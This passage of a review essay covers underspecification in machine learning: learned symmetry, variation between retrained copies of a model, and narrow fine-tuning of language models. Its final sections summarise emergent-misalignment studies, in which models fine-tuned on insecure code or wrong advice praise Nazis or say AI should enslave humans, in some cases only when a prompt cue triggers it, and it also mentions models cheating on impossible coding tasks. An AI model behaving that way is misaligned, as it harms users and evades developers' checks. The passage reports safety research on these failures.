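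Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries that are not built into their architecture. That is a broad conclusion to draw from experiments on small images of digits. Their theory assumes that the kernel stays fixed, and they acknowledge that networks whose features change substantially in training might learn some symmetries, at least on other data.

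### Small transformations in training, larger ones in testing

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion for some symmetries. They trained transformers with about 51,000 parameters to classify objects represented as 3D point clouds. The architecture does not enforce rotation, translation or scale symmetry, so the models could learn these symmetries only from augmentation, which supplied a limited number of randomly transformed copies of each object.

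In the first experiments, the training and test transformations came from the same range. The transformers needed few copies to learn symmetries that preserve angles, namely translation, rotation, reflection and uniform scaling. They needed many more to learn stretching and shearing, and accuracy still stayed lower. Stretching could change what an object is, so one dataset contains only shapes that differ in topology, such as a sphere, a torus and two linked tori. A stretched torus still has one hole, so its label remains correct and the difficulty must come from learning the symmetry. On ModelNet10, which has objects in ten categories, combinations such as rotation with translation were harder to learn than either alone. One likely reason is that rotation and translation together have six degrees of freedom, while each alone has three, so the same number of copies covers the possibilities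 more thinly.

To test extrapolation, Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained on small transformations and tested on larger ones from a separate range. Object coordinates ran from −1 to 1 before augmentation.

| Transformation | Training range | Extrapolation range | Transformer's result beyond the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 1 to 1.5 times | 1.5 to 2 times | Little difficulty |
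| Rotation, with or without reflection | 0° to 90° | 90° to 180° | Slightly less accurate than PointNet |
| Translation | 0 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 | The weakest of the three |

PointNet is a specialised architecture with modules that can learn to align a cloud of points before classifying it. DeepSets, a simpler architecture that processes each point separately and adds up the results, was close to random guessing on the larger translations. All three models had about the same number of parameters and saw the same kinds of augmented data, so the differences come from their architectures. On translation, the transformer was slightly more accurate than PointNet and its outputs changed less. In a further test on predicting molecular properties, the transformer again extrapolated worst on translation, and more augmented copies from the small training range also improved predictions in the larger range.

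### What the attention scores compute

A transformer's attention score for a pair of points determines how much information passes from one to the other. Leaving normalisation aside, the score in the first layer has the form xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ represent the points and B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the dot product of xᵢ and xⱼ, which stays the same when both points are rotated together. For example, the points (1, 2) and (3, 1) have a dot product of 5. A quarter-turn takes them to (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), whose dot product is also 5. A matrix B that kept only the first coordinates would give 3 before the turn and 2 after it.

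A transformer that learned such a B from rotations below 90° would therefore be invariant to larger rotations too. Santos-Escriche and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough to keep the attention weights the same. Rotation only has to preserve the differences between one point's scores, because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the weights. In a transformer trained with 16 rotated copies of each object, the attention weights hardly changed when the test objects were rotated.

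Scale invariance is nearly built into transformers, which normally include layer normalisation. This step subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) give the same result.

For translation, the trained transformers concentrated attention on a single landmark point and appeared to subtract its position from those of the other points. These relative positions stay the same when the object moves. However, again ignoring normalisation, moving the object by t changes the difference between point i's scores for points j and k by tᵀB(xⱼ − xₖ). This term grows with the distance moved, so a large enough shift may change the landmark, which would help explain why translation extrapolated worst. These mechanisms fit the recorded activations, and stripped-down models confirmed that the parts involved can produce the invariance. Santos-Escriche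 and colleagues leave to future work the interventions that would test whether the full models depend on these mechanisms.

### Whether the two results conflict

The experiments differ in the form of the input. Rotating a cloud of points changes every point's coordinates in the same way, and a transformer's scores can easily stay the same under that change. Rotating a picture moves brightness values from one pixel to another, and none of Perin and Deny's three architectures has a built-in quantity that this leaves unchanged. The transformers trained on point clouds could therefore extrapolate with an operation that their architecture already provides. This is compatible with Perin and Deny's kernel account, as are the poor results of DeepSets on the point-cloud task.

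The two studies also withheld different data. Perin and Deny withheld one pose of one class, which tests whether a network transfers a symmetry from classes seen in every pose to a class with a pose missing. Santos-Escriche and colleagues withheld large transformations of every class, which tests whether a network extends a symmetry beyond the range it was trained on. Success on one test does not imply success on the other. Running the left-out-pose test on point clouds would show how much of the disagreement between the studies comes from using pixels as input.

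Both designs test unseen members of orbits that have other members in the training support. Neither tests an orbit entirely outside the support, such as that of a new kind of object, where invariance does not determine the label.

Wang also trained on a limited range of orientations and tested on the rest, but used models that predict how a scene will change. A network without built-in symmetry had errors about 13 times as large outside the training range as inside it in two dimensions, and 17 times as large in three. Augmenting the training data with the whole rotation group reduced the ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46. This evidence is weak because it comes from one author's small experiments on a laptop.

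### Augmentation or architecture

If the designer knows the symmetry, augmenting the data with the whole group means the model does not have to extrapolate along any orbit that contains a training point. The choice between augmentation and a built-in symmetry then depends on their accuracy and how much computation they need.

The best-known case is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold 2 had a symmetry-respecting architecture, whereas AlphaFold 3 relies on augmentation. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, report that AlphaFold 3's developers found no benefit in equivariant architectures. Several other models of molecules and materials have since made the same change. Santos-Escriche and colleagues attribute the trend to simpler models that perform similarly and require less compute. However, the two AlphaFold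 systems differ in many ways besides symmetry, so their success is weak evidence about what symmetry alone contributes.

In a more controlled comparison, Brehmer and colleagues trained a standard transformer and an equivariant one of similar design to predict the motion of colliding rigid objects. When both models used the same number of arithmetic operations in training, the equivariant one had about half the loss at every level tested, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. It also needed fewer distinct training examples, but augmentation closed that gap when the standard model made thousands of passes through a small dataset. Comparing the models by operation count somewhat favors the equivariant one, because its code used the hardware less efficiently, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time.

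Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale. They trained four architectures on up to 34 million molecular configurations to predict energies and forces, and fitted the loss as a constant times C^(−γ), where C is computation. The exponent γ was 0.142 for a network without rotational symmetry and 0.403 for the one with the richest equivariant features. Ten times the computation therefore cuts the loss by about 28% in the unconstrained network and 60% in the equivariant one. The gap also widened when they measured training time instead of operations.

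Adding five rotated copies of each molecule to the training data left the unconstrained network's exponent unchanged and made training take six times as much computation. When the network was trained for 100 passes on 1% of the data, this augmentation prevented overfitting and restored the exponent of about 0.14, but the gap to the equivariant network kept growing.

Symmetry alone may not produce these exponents. The four architectures also differ in how many atoms each message involves, and richer geometric features raised the best architecture's exponent without changing its symmetry. Brehmer and colleagues compared two more closely matched models on a different task and found a roughly constant advantage for built-in symmetry. The studies make it hard to argue that scale removes the value of built-in symmetry, at least for three-dimensional physics.

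Built-in symmetry does not always help most when data are scarce, contrary to common belief. In *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization*, Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2025) predicted molecular properties with a network that describes each atom's surroundings in a local coordinate frame, which makes it exactly equivariant. On small datasets, this network had a higher error than a version trained with augmentation instead, but its error fell faster with more data.

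All three experiments that compare architecture against augmentation measure accuracy on new examples of the kind used in training. They show which method learns more efficiently on the support, but not how an augmented network behaves outside it.

### Learned symmetry away from the data

Measurements on individual networks suggest that learned symmetry weakens outside the training data. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022), Gruver, Finzi and colleagues evaluated 410 image classifiers. Larger models, larger datasets and modern training methods increased equivariance more than an architectural change designed to increase it. But the classifiers were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the gap was larger for images from outside the training distribution.

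*Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves that the average prediction of an ensemble of infinitely wide networks trained with full augmentation is equivariant at every input and every stage of training, even though the individual networks are not. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2024) shows that the result does not depend on infinite width.

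A small network with one input shows why. Suppose again that the intended function is odd and the designer augments the data to match. Reversing the signs of some weights turns any network f(x) into its mirror, −f(−x). If the initial weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, a network and its mirror are equally likely at the start. Each training step on the augmented data keeps them mirror images, so they remain equally likely. The augmented network in the earlier example gave 7 at x = 5 and −4 at x = −5. Its mirror gives 4 and −7, and the average of the two is 5.5 and −5.5, which is odd.

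The theorem makes the ensemble's predictions consistent across an orbit, but the data still do not determine the value 5.5. The argument also requires the designer to know the symmetry and apply it to every example. In the left-out-pose experiment, the upright 5s are missing, so the training data are not symmetric and the theorem does not apply, no matter how many networks are in the ensemble.

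## Repeated training of the same system

The averaging result for ensembles concerns networks that start from different random weights. Comparing the individual networks tests how much their behaviour depends on those starting weights.

A researcher runs one training pipeline many times, changing only a choice that should not matter. This is usually the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. After confirming that the copies score almost the same on held-out data, the researcher runs them on a stress test, whose inputs probe something the held-out data do not, such as photographs from an unfamiliar camera. If the copies behave differently there, the data and the rest of the pipeline together do not determine that behaviour.

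In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies shared their pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a final layer and the order of the examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out pairs. But on pairs with the same words and different meanings, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Later work, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), sorted the copies into a group that used syntax and a group that mostly compared words. The two groups lie in separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights.

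### Images, retinas and hospital records

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues turned this design into a general protocol and applied it across several fields. For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from a single checkpoint pretrained on a much bigger collection. They stress-tested the models on digitally damaged ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

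| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation | BiT: mean accuracy | BiT: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and held-out accuracy did not predict which copies would do well on the pixelated images. But average accuracy also fell by 56 percentage points, so the drop the copies shared was far larger than the differences between them.

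Copies with similar scores can also disagree on many inputs. The ResNet-50 copies scored almost the same on ObjectNet, yet two copies gave different labels to 51% of its images on average, compared with 25% of ordinary ImageNet images of the same kinds of object. Comparing answers input by input is therefore more informative than comparing overall scores.

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, using images from four types of camera. The copies' AUCs varied more on images from a fifth type than on the standard test set. The fifth-camera set had only 287 images, which alone would increase the variation, but the difference was still significant after accounting for the set's size (p = 0.007). Two of the copies were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras but clearly differed in calibration on the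 fifth.

Another model predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. Doctors order extra blood tests, often at unusual hours, for patients who worry them, so the timing and choice of tests help to predict the illness. These signals depend on hospital routine, which may change. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 copies of the model, with five seeds for each of three network types. They then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between copies. Two copies that differed only in their seed changed many of their decisions on the altered records, mostly for different patients or at different times.

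Such differences can come from redundant inputs, as a simpler case shows. Many genetic variants are almost redundant, because people who carry one usually carry its neighbour too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each using a different selection of one variant from every cluster of related variants. The predictors performed about equally well on British patients, but their performance varied much more on patients of other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135. Similarly, in the earlier example with x₁ = x₂, any division of the weight between the two features fitted the data.

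### Later replications

The effect also appears in recent, larger models. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (*Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, 2026) adapted a speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of English recordings. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the share of words the copies got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a different collection, Common Voice, it differed by up to 8.57 points, and the copy that did best on the first collection did worst.

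All six copies started from identical weights, so the seed could affect training only through the order of the examples and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Most of the spread remained when Ginjala and colleagues turned dropout off. Adapting the model on 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the spread on most measures but did not remove it.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 copies of a small transformer on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving any coordinates. They then fine-tuned each copy to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The median copy was 89% accurate on held-out examples of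 this kind. On questions that mixed the two regions, the copies' accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

The seed does not affect every behaviour equally. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that three fine-tuned copies of a 35-billion-parameter language model always reasoned in Greek, as intended, but the share of responses missing the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Their accuracy also varied, so they are not a clean example of copies with equal scores. The contrast between behaviours is clearer in the 100 copies of BERT, which behaved much alike on five of the stress test's six main categories.

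Scale may reduce disagreement on ordinary inputs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of language models trained from different random seeds. The predictions became similar early in training, moved apart, and then slowly became similar again. This second convergence was faster in larger models and never happened in smaller ones. The result does not show that large models also agree on inputs outside the support, and the BiT copies still varied on damaged images.

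### Test-set noise

Two trained copies of a network that are equally good will usually score differently on a finite test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured this by training a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and some copies exceeded 95%. When Jordan split the test images in half, the top quarter of copies on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other half, so their advantage was almost entirely luck.

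A simple model explains the spread. Suppose that a share εᵢ of the copies gets image i wrong, and that each copy's errors on different images are independent. The variance of the score on n images is the sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), divided by n². Images that every copy gets right, or every copy gets wrong, add nothing to the variance. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. This pattern did not hold when the copies were trained on one distribution and tested on another, where there were real differences in quality between them.

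A stress test therefore needs its own check for noise. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the uncertainty due to the choice of recordings shrank ninefold, but the spread between seeds hardly changed, so the copies did differ. Differences between seeds can be less stable on other tasks. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares networks by the share of inputs whose label provably stays the same under small changes. Seeds that did well on one set of handwritten digits also did well on another, but for images of frost on Mars the correlation between two test sets fell as low as 31%.

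### What agreement between copies can show

Each trained copy is a sample from the functions that the pipeline tends to return. If two copies match on the support but differ at some input outside it, like f and g in the non-uniqueness proof, the data do not determine the function at that input. Copies trained on a finite sample match only approximately on the support, so part of the spread between them may be estimation error that more data would remove. The smaller spread after 960 hours of speech may be partly estimation error.

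Agreement among copies is weaker evidence, because a rare alternative may not appear among the copies trained. In Yang and Park's experiment, 15 of the 278 copies, or 5.4%, scored at least 30% on the mixed questions. A researcher who trained only six copies would have about a 72% chance of seeing none of these, and one who trained 50 would still have about a 6% chance. If the pipeline never produces a particular function, training more copies will not reveal it.

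Yang and Park also trained a variant in which no pretraining statement connected the Americas with the rest of the world. Although the data then contained little information about how the two maps fit together, all 30 fine-tuning runs scored between 5% and 20% on the mixed questions, a narrower range than in the main experiment.

Coding models provide an analogy to repeated training. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that, when a coding model wrote ten programs for each incomplete task description in one benchmark, all ten behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model. On those tasks, the model had settled on one reading of a description that allowed several. Retraining produces new models rather than repeated answers from the same model, but in both cases agreement can come from a shared preference.

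D'Amour and colleagues call their ensembles "a conservative indicator" of what a pipeline leaves open, because they changed little besides the seed, while real pipelines also involve arbitrary choices of learning rate, batch size and data format. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 copies of a network on financial data and found that equally accurate copies often gave conflicting explanations for the same decision. Averaging the copies made the explanations more consistent, but averaging does not correct a wrong preference that the copies share.

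### Searching for predictors that differ

Other functions that fit the data may be easier to find by looking for them directly. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train several networks together and penalise them for relying on the same features. At each training input they compute every network's gradient, which lists how strongly its output responds to each pixel. The penalty for a pair of networks is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients. It is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular gradients, and 0.5 for the gradients (1, 0) and (1, 1).

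With this penalty alone, networks learn to respond to different isolated pixels, and such differences mean little in real pictures. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty that keeps each gradient close to the directions in which natural images vary.

They tested the method on pictures made of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four tiles indicated the correct label. In each of four test sets, only one tile did. The best of eight ordinarily trained networks reached 99.8% when that tile was the handwritten digit, but only about 50%, or chance, for each of the other tiles. Comparing these networks would not have suggested that the other tiles were also predictive. Among eight networks trained with the two penalties and then briefly without them, one reached 91% on house numbers, one 81% on clothing and one 67% on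 vehicles.

The four rules are not equally good alternatives, however. Even a network trained on data where only the vehicle was informative reached just 68.6%, so a network that used only vehicles would also be less accurate than the digit rule on held-out data.

A second test was to recognise tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals. Teney and colleagues kept the features of a trained network fixed and retrained only its final linear classifier. With ordinary training, accuracy at a new hospital was 68.4% and varied by about 0.1 points between seeds. The usual loss for a linear classifier has no separate minima, so every seed leads to nearly the same weights. When they trained 12 classifiers with the penalties, accuracies at the new hospital fell both above and below 68.4%, and the best classifier averaged 81.6%. The same features therefore supported very different classifiers, and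 the agreement between seeds under ordinary training reflected the method's bias toward one of them.

Held-out accuracy at the training hospitals did not show which classifier would do best at a new hospital, and the best classifier for one new hospital was usually not the best for another. Teney and colleagues conclude that one cannot select a model for new conditions from in-domain accuracy without further assumptions, though they allow that it may still be a useful rule of thumb. The BiT results give some support for the rule of thumb, since copies with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on ObjectNet (rank correlation 0.47), although not on the damaged images.

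The 81.6% depends on using labels from the new hospital to choose the classifier. Fewer than 1,000 labelled images from there, 1% of the total, were enough to rank the classifiers almost perfectly. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) proposes a similar two-stage method, which learns different functions that fit the training data and then uses a small amount of additional data to choose between them. As with validation near the boundary of a training window, the information used to make the choice comes from outside the original support.

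### Constraints from clinicians

Expert knowledge can also narrow the choice of predictor. D'Amour and colleagues argue that if several predictors fit equally well, requiring a desirable property should not reduce held-out performance. In a preliminary test, the kidney model performed just as well on held-out records without time stamps in its input.

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tried this with prostate cancer. They used records of 85,432 patients to train a model that adds up many small decision trees to predict survival ten years after treatment. Predicted survival sometimes rose as the cancer became more advanced, even with everything else held fixed. They surveyed five clinicians and chose nine features, including age, tumour stage and the level of PSA, a blood marker, for which a higher value should never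 improve predicted survival. They then retrained the model with these nine constraints.

The AUC was 0.77 with and without the constraints. In repeated experiments on smaller samples, the constraints improved performance with 100 or 200 patients and made no difference to it with larger samples of up to 8,000. The predictions of the constrained and unconstrained models differed at every sample size. When Vallon and colleagues reversed the constraints, so that a higher value could never reduce predicted survival, performance fell at every size. Testing on held-out data can therefore reveal a badly wrong constraint.

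The constraints also determine little outside the support. They limit predicted survival there on only one side, and trees already satisfy that limit because they extrapolate as constants. The visible changes occurred at PSA levels and tumour stages that the data included.

In a further experiment, six clinicians compared explanations from the two models for 216 patients, without knowing how the models differed. They preferred the constrained model 47.7% of the time, which is consistent with having no preference. They were more likely to choose it when the explanations differed more (p = 0.031), but only one clinician judged the explanations for each patient.

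All the performance figures come from held-out patients in the same national database who were diagnosed in 2004 or 2005. The study did not test whether the constrained model would predict better for patients diagnosed later or treated elsewhere.

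## Experiments on narrow fine-tuning of language models

The 100 copies of BERT started from the same pretrained weights and were then trained on a single task. Developers similarly pretrain most language models to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then fine-tune them on a much smaller set of examples that show how they should reply. In **narrow fine-tuning**, all the examples come from one small domain, such as requests for computer code, although people may later ask the model about anything.

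### Lessons that fit the same examples

The input here is a prompt (all the text before the reply), and the output is a probability for every possible reply. The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the reply in the data. If every training prompt asks for code, the loss does not depend on how the model answers a question about marriage.

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every subject, and its loss does not include the pretraining text. The fine-tuning examples therefore do not constrain the answers that the model learned in pretraining on other subjects. Whether and how those answers change depends on the learning algorithm and on the **pretrained prior**, the preferences among possible generalizations that the model carries from pretraining into fine-tuning.

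Suppose that the examples show an assistant answering simple programming requests with code that contains a security hole, without any warning. At least four lessons fit:

- Put security holes in code, and answer everything else as before.
- Do careless work on every request.
- Harm the user whenever there is an opportunity.
- Harm the user whenever the prompt looks like the training prompts.

All four lead to the same replies on the training prompts, so validation on held-out coding requests cannot tell them apart.

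### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the data had 6,000 examples, each pairing a request, such as one for a function that copies a file, with code that had a vulnerability. Nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure.

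The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. It sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, praised the Nazis, or suggested electrocution as a cure for boredom. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. This result is called **emergent misalignment**, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the same code also lowered alignment scores in GPT-4.1 and two recent Qwen models.

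In a talk on the study, co-author Evans (2025) said that the model still refused most harmful requests, unlike a model fine-tuned to accept them, so it had not simply lost its safety training. The effect also depended on the number of different examples. The technology news site The Decoder reported that 500 unique examples produced little misalignment, and Betley and colleagues found that training on the same data several times did not strengthen the effect.

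### The same code, requested for teaching

Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, the requests stayed the same but the replies contained secure code, and the model showed no misalignment. In the other, the insecure replies stayed the same but the user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. This model showed essentially no misalignment either.

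The prior-odds formula suggests why the request matters so much. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the pretrained prior gives a weight of 1,000 to an assistant that is helpful everywhere, 1 to an assistant that harms the user only in code, and 10 to an assistant that harms the user everywhere. General harm then starts out ten times as probable as harm confined to code.

In the main experiment, the data rule out the helpful assistant, which would hardly ever add a security hole that nobody asked for. The other two fit every example equally well, so their odds stay at 10 to 1 in favor of general harm however many examples there are. General harm therefore has a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. In the control, the helpful assistant also writes the insecure code, because the user asked for it. All three then fit the examples equally well, so the helpful assistant keeps its initial probability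 of 1,000/1,011, or about 99%.

The code is identical in both datasets, so the control shows that the insecure code alone does not produce the broad harm. It gives no information about the odds of 10 to 1. If harm confined to code had been ten times as probable as general harm, the control would have had the same result, but the main experiment would probably have produced a model that wrote bad code and answered other questions normally. The main experiment is therefore the evidence that the pretrained prior gives general harm substantial weight.

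Real fine-tuning is not exact Bayesian updating, and a misalignment rate of 20% does not correspond directly to any of these probabilities. Evans describes a more gradual process, in which each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious because insecure code is unlikely from a good assistant and more likely from a malicious one. Malice on coding prompts alone would be enough to fit the data, but no training example penalises malice on other prompts.

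An experiment on a model without assistant training gives further evidence that the wording around the code matters. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same insecure code with the speakers labeled either as "user" and "assistant" or as two users. With the first labels, 58% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 6% with the second. With secure code, the rates were 3% and 2% respectively.

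### Harm that depends on the prompt

The teaching control showed little or no misalignment on the original questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated it with GPT-4.1 and also asked the questions inside a prompt that resembled the training data, with a remark that the answer was for a class and for legitimate purposes. With this prompt, the misalignment rate rose from near zero to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both kinds of prompt. GPT-4o models trained on the teaching data showed only 0.3% even with the added remark, so the effect depends on the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) also found that a short system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) that mentioned teaching a class on cybersecurity could bring out some misalignment in models trained on the teaching data.

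A developer might try to rule out general harm by adding harmless examples. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and 80% ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

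They obtained similar results with insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The coding cue in the table is a system prompt that tells the model to write its answer inside Python code.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, coding cue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
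| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Near 0 | 0.41% |

The helpful conversations extend the support of the fine-tuning data to ordinary chat, so they are evidence against the lesson of harming the user everywhere. They are not evidence against the fourth lesson on the list, harm that depends on the look of the prompt, because a model that had learned that lesson would also answer ordinary questions helpfully. The last row shows that training on helpful conversations afterwards, instead of mixing them in, almost removed the behaviour under the cue as well.

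### Bad advice, and recovery

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) then showed that broad misalignment can arise without training on code. The OpenAI researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Wrong answers in every domain caused broad misalignment, and correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

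GPT-4o itself had written the wrong answers after being instructed to be incorrect, so they might have carried hints of general malice beyond the errors themselves. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and receives only a score for each. When the score rewarded inaccurate replies, OpenAI's o3-mini became misaligned in many of the domains. A score conveys much less than a full reply, so this result makes it less plausible that hints in the text caused the misalignment. It also suggests that the model needs little information to learn the general lesson.

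Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many personas, or characters with consistent traits, and that fine-tuning strengthens the ones that make the training replies more probable. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad advice more probable, but it also makes the model behave badly in other ways. In support, they report an internal feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and becomes more active in the misaligned models.

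Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code again, this time on secure code. After 35 training steps of four examples each, misalignment had fallen to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Since 140 examples contain very little direct information about the model's behaviour on other subjects, the pretrained prior must account for most of the recovery, as it did for most of the misalignment.

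The recovery was incomplete on a wider set of tests, where some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, which makes sense because the health examples don't show how to write code.

In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models also seemed to recover almost at once, but a difference in the length of the training replies explained most of the speed. When the lengths were evened out, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The same artefact may not explain the OpenAI result, but reply length is an example of an accidental feature that can change what a model learns from a few examples.

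### Training on good behaviour

Training on good examples from one domain might improve a model's behavior in others, just as bad examples can worsen it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They wrote conversations in twelve domains. Each conversation called for one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction or caution about risks. They used these conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for showing the trait. A baseline model received the same amount of training on standard data only.

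The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other teams had built independently, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

In a stricter test, the 5% came only from conversations about health. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On impossible coding tasks, which can lead a model to cheat, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On a version of Betley and colleagues' misalignment questions, the model's score rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, an increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

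Jagadeesh and colleagues also kept the conversations from all twelve domains but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This produced no significant gain on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits produced significant gains on seven. This control kept the prompts and changed the rewards, much as the control with code for teaching kept the replies and changed the requests. In both cases, the broad effect depended on which reply the training favoured for a given prompt, and the subject matter alone was not enough to produce it.

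Trait training also seemed to protect against later damage. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, a model without any reinforcement learning lost 0.36 points on the misalignment questions, while the trait-trained model lost 0.08. On health questions, the subject of the bad advice, the losses were closer, at 0.35 and 0.31 on the main benchmark. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any kind of reinforcement learning might have had this protective effect, because the comparison model had none. Their error bars reflect variation between sampled answers, so they do not show how much the gains would vary between training runs.

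### Ethical theories that project unequally

A general improvement in safety could mean that fine-tuning only strengthens a vague preference for being good. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) look for a more specific effect by asking how well different ethical theories project from a few training examples to new questions. They take the word "projectable" from Goodman, who applied it to predicates such as "green" as opposed to "grue".

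They first trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to be helpful but not safe. More than 90% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They then wrote four constitutions, or lists of principles. Three were based on ethical theories: consequentialism (which judges actions by their results), deontology (which judges them by moral rules) and virtue ethics (which emphasises good character). The fourth, called "Subordinate", told the model to serve human authority. Another model used one constitution at a time to criticise and rewrite harmful replies, and the rewritten replies became training data.

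For each constitution, a broad model was trained on 500 safety examples of many kinds, one narrow model on 500 examples about harassment alone, and another on 500 examples about illegal acts alone. Each model was also trained on 500 ordinary helpful examples. On a general safety test, even the worst narrow model gave harmful replies about 56 percentage points less often than the starting model.

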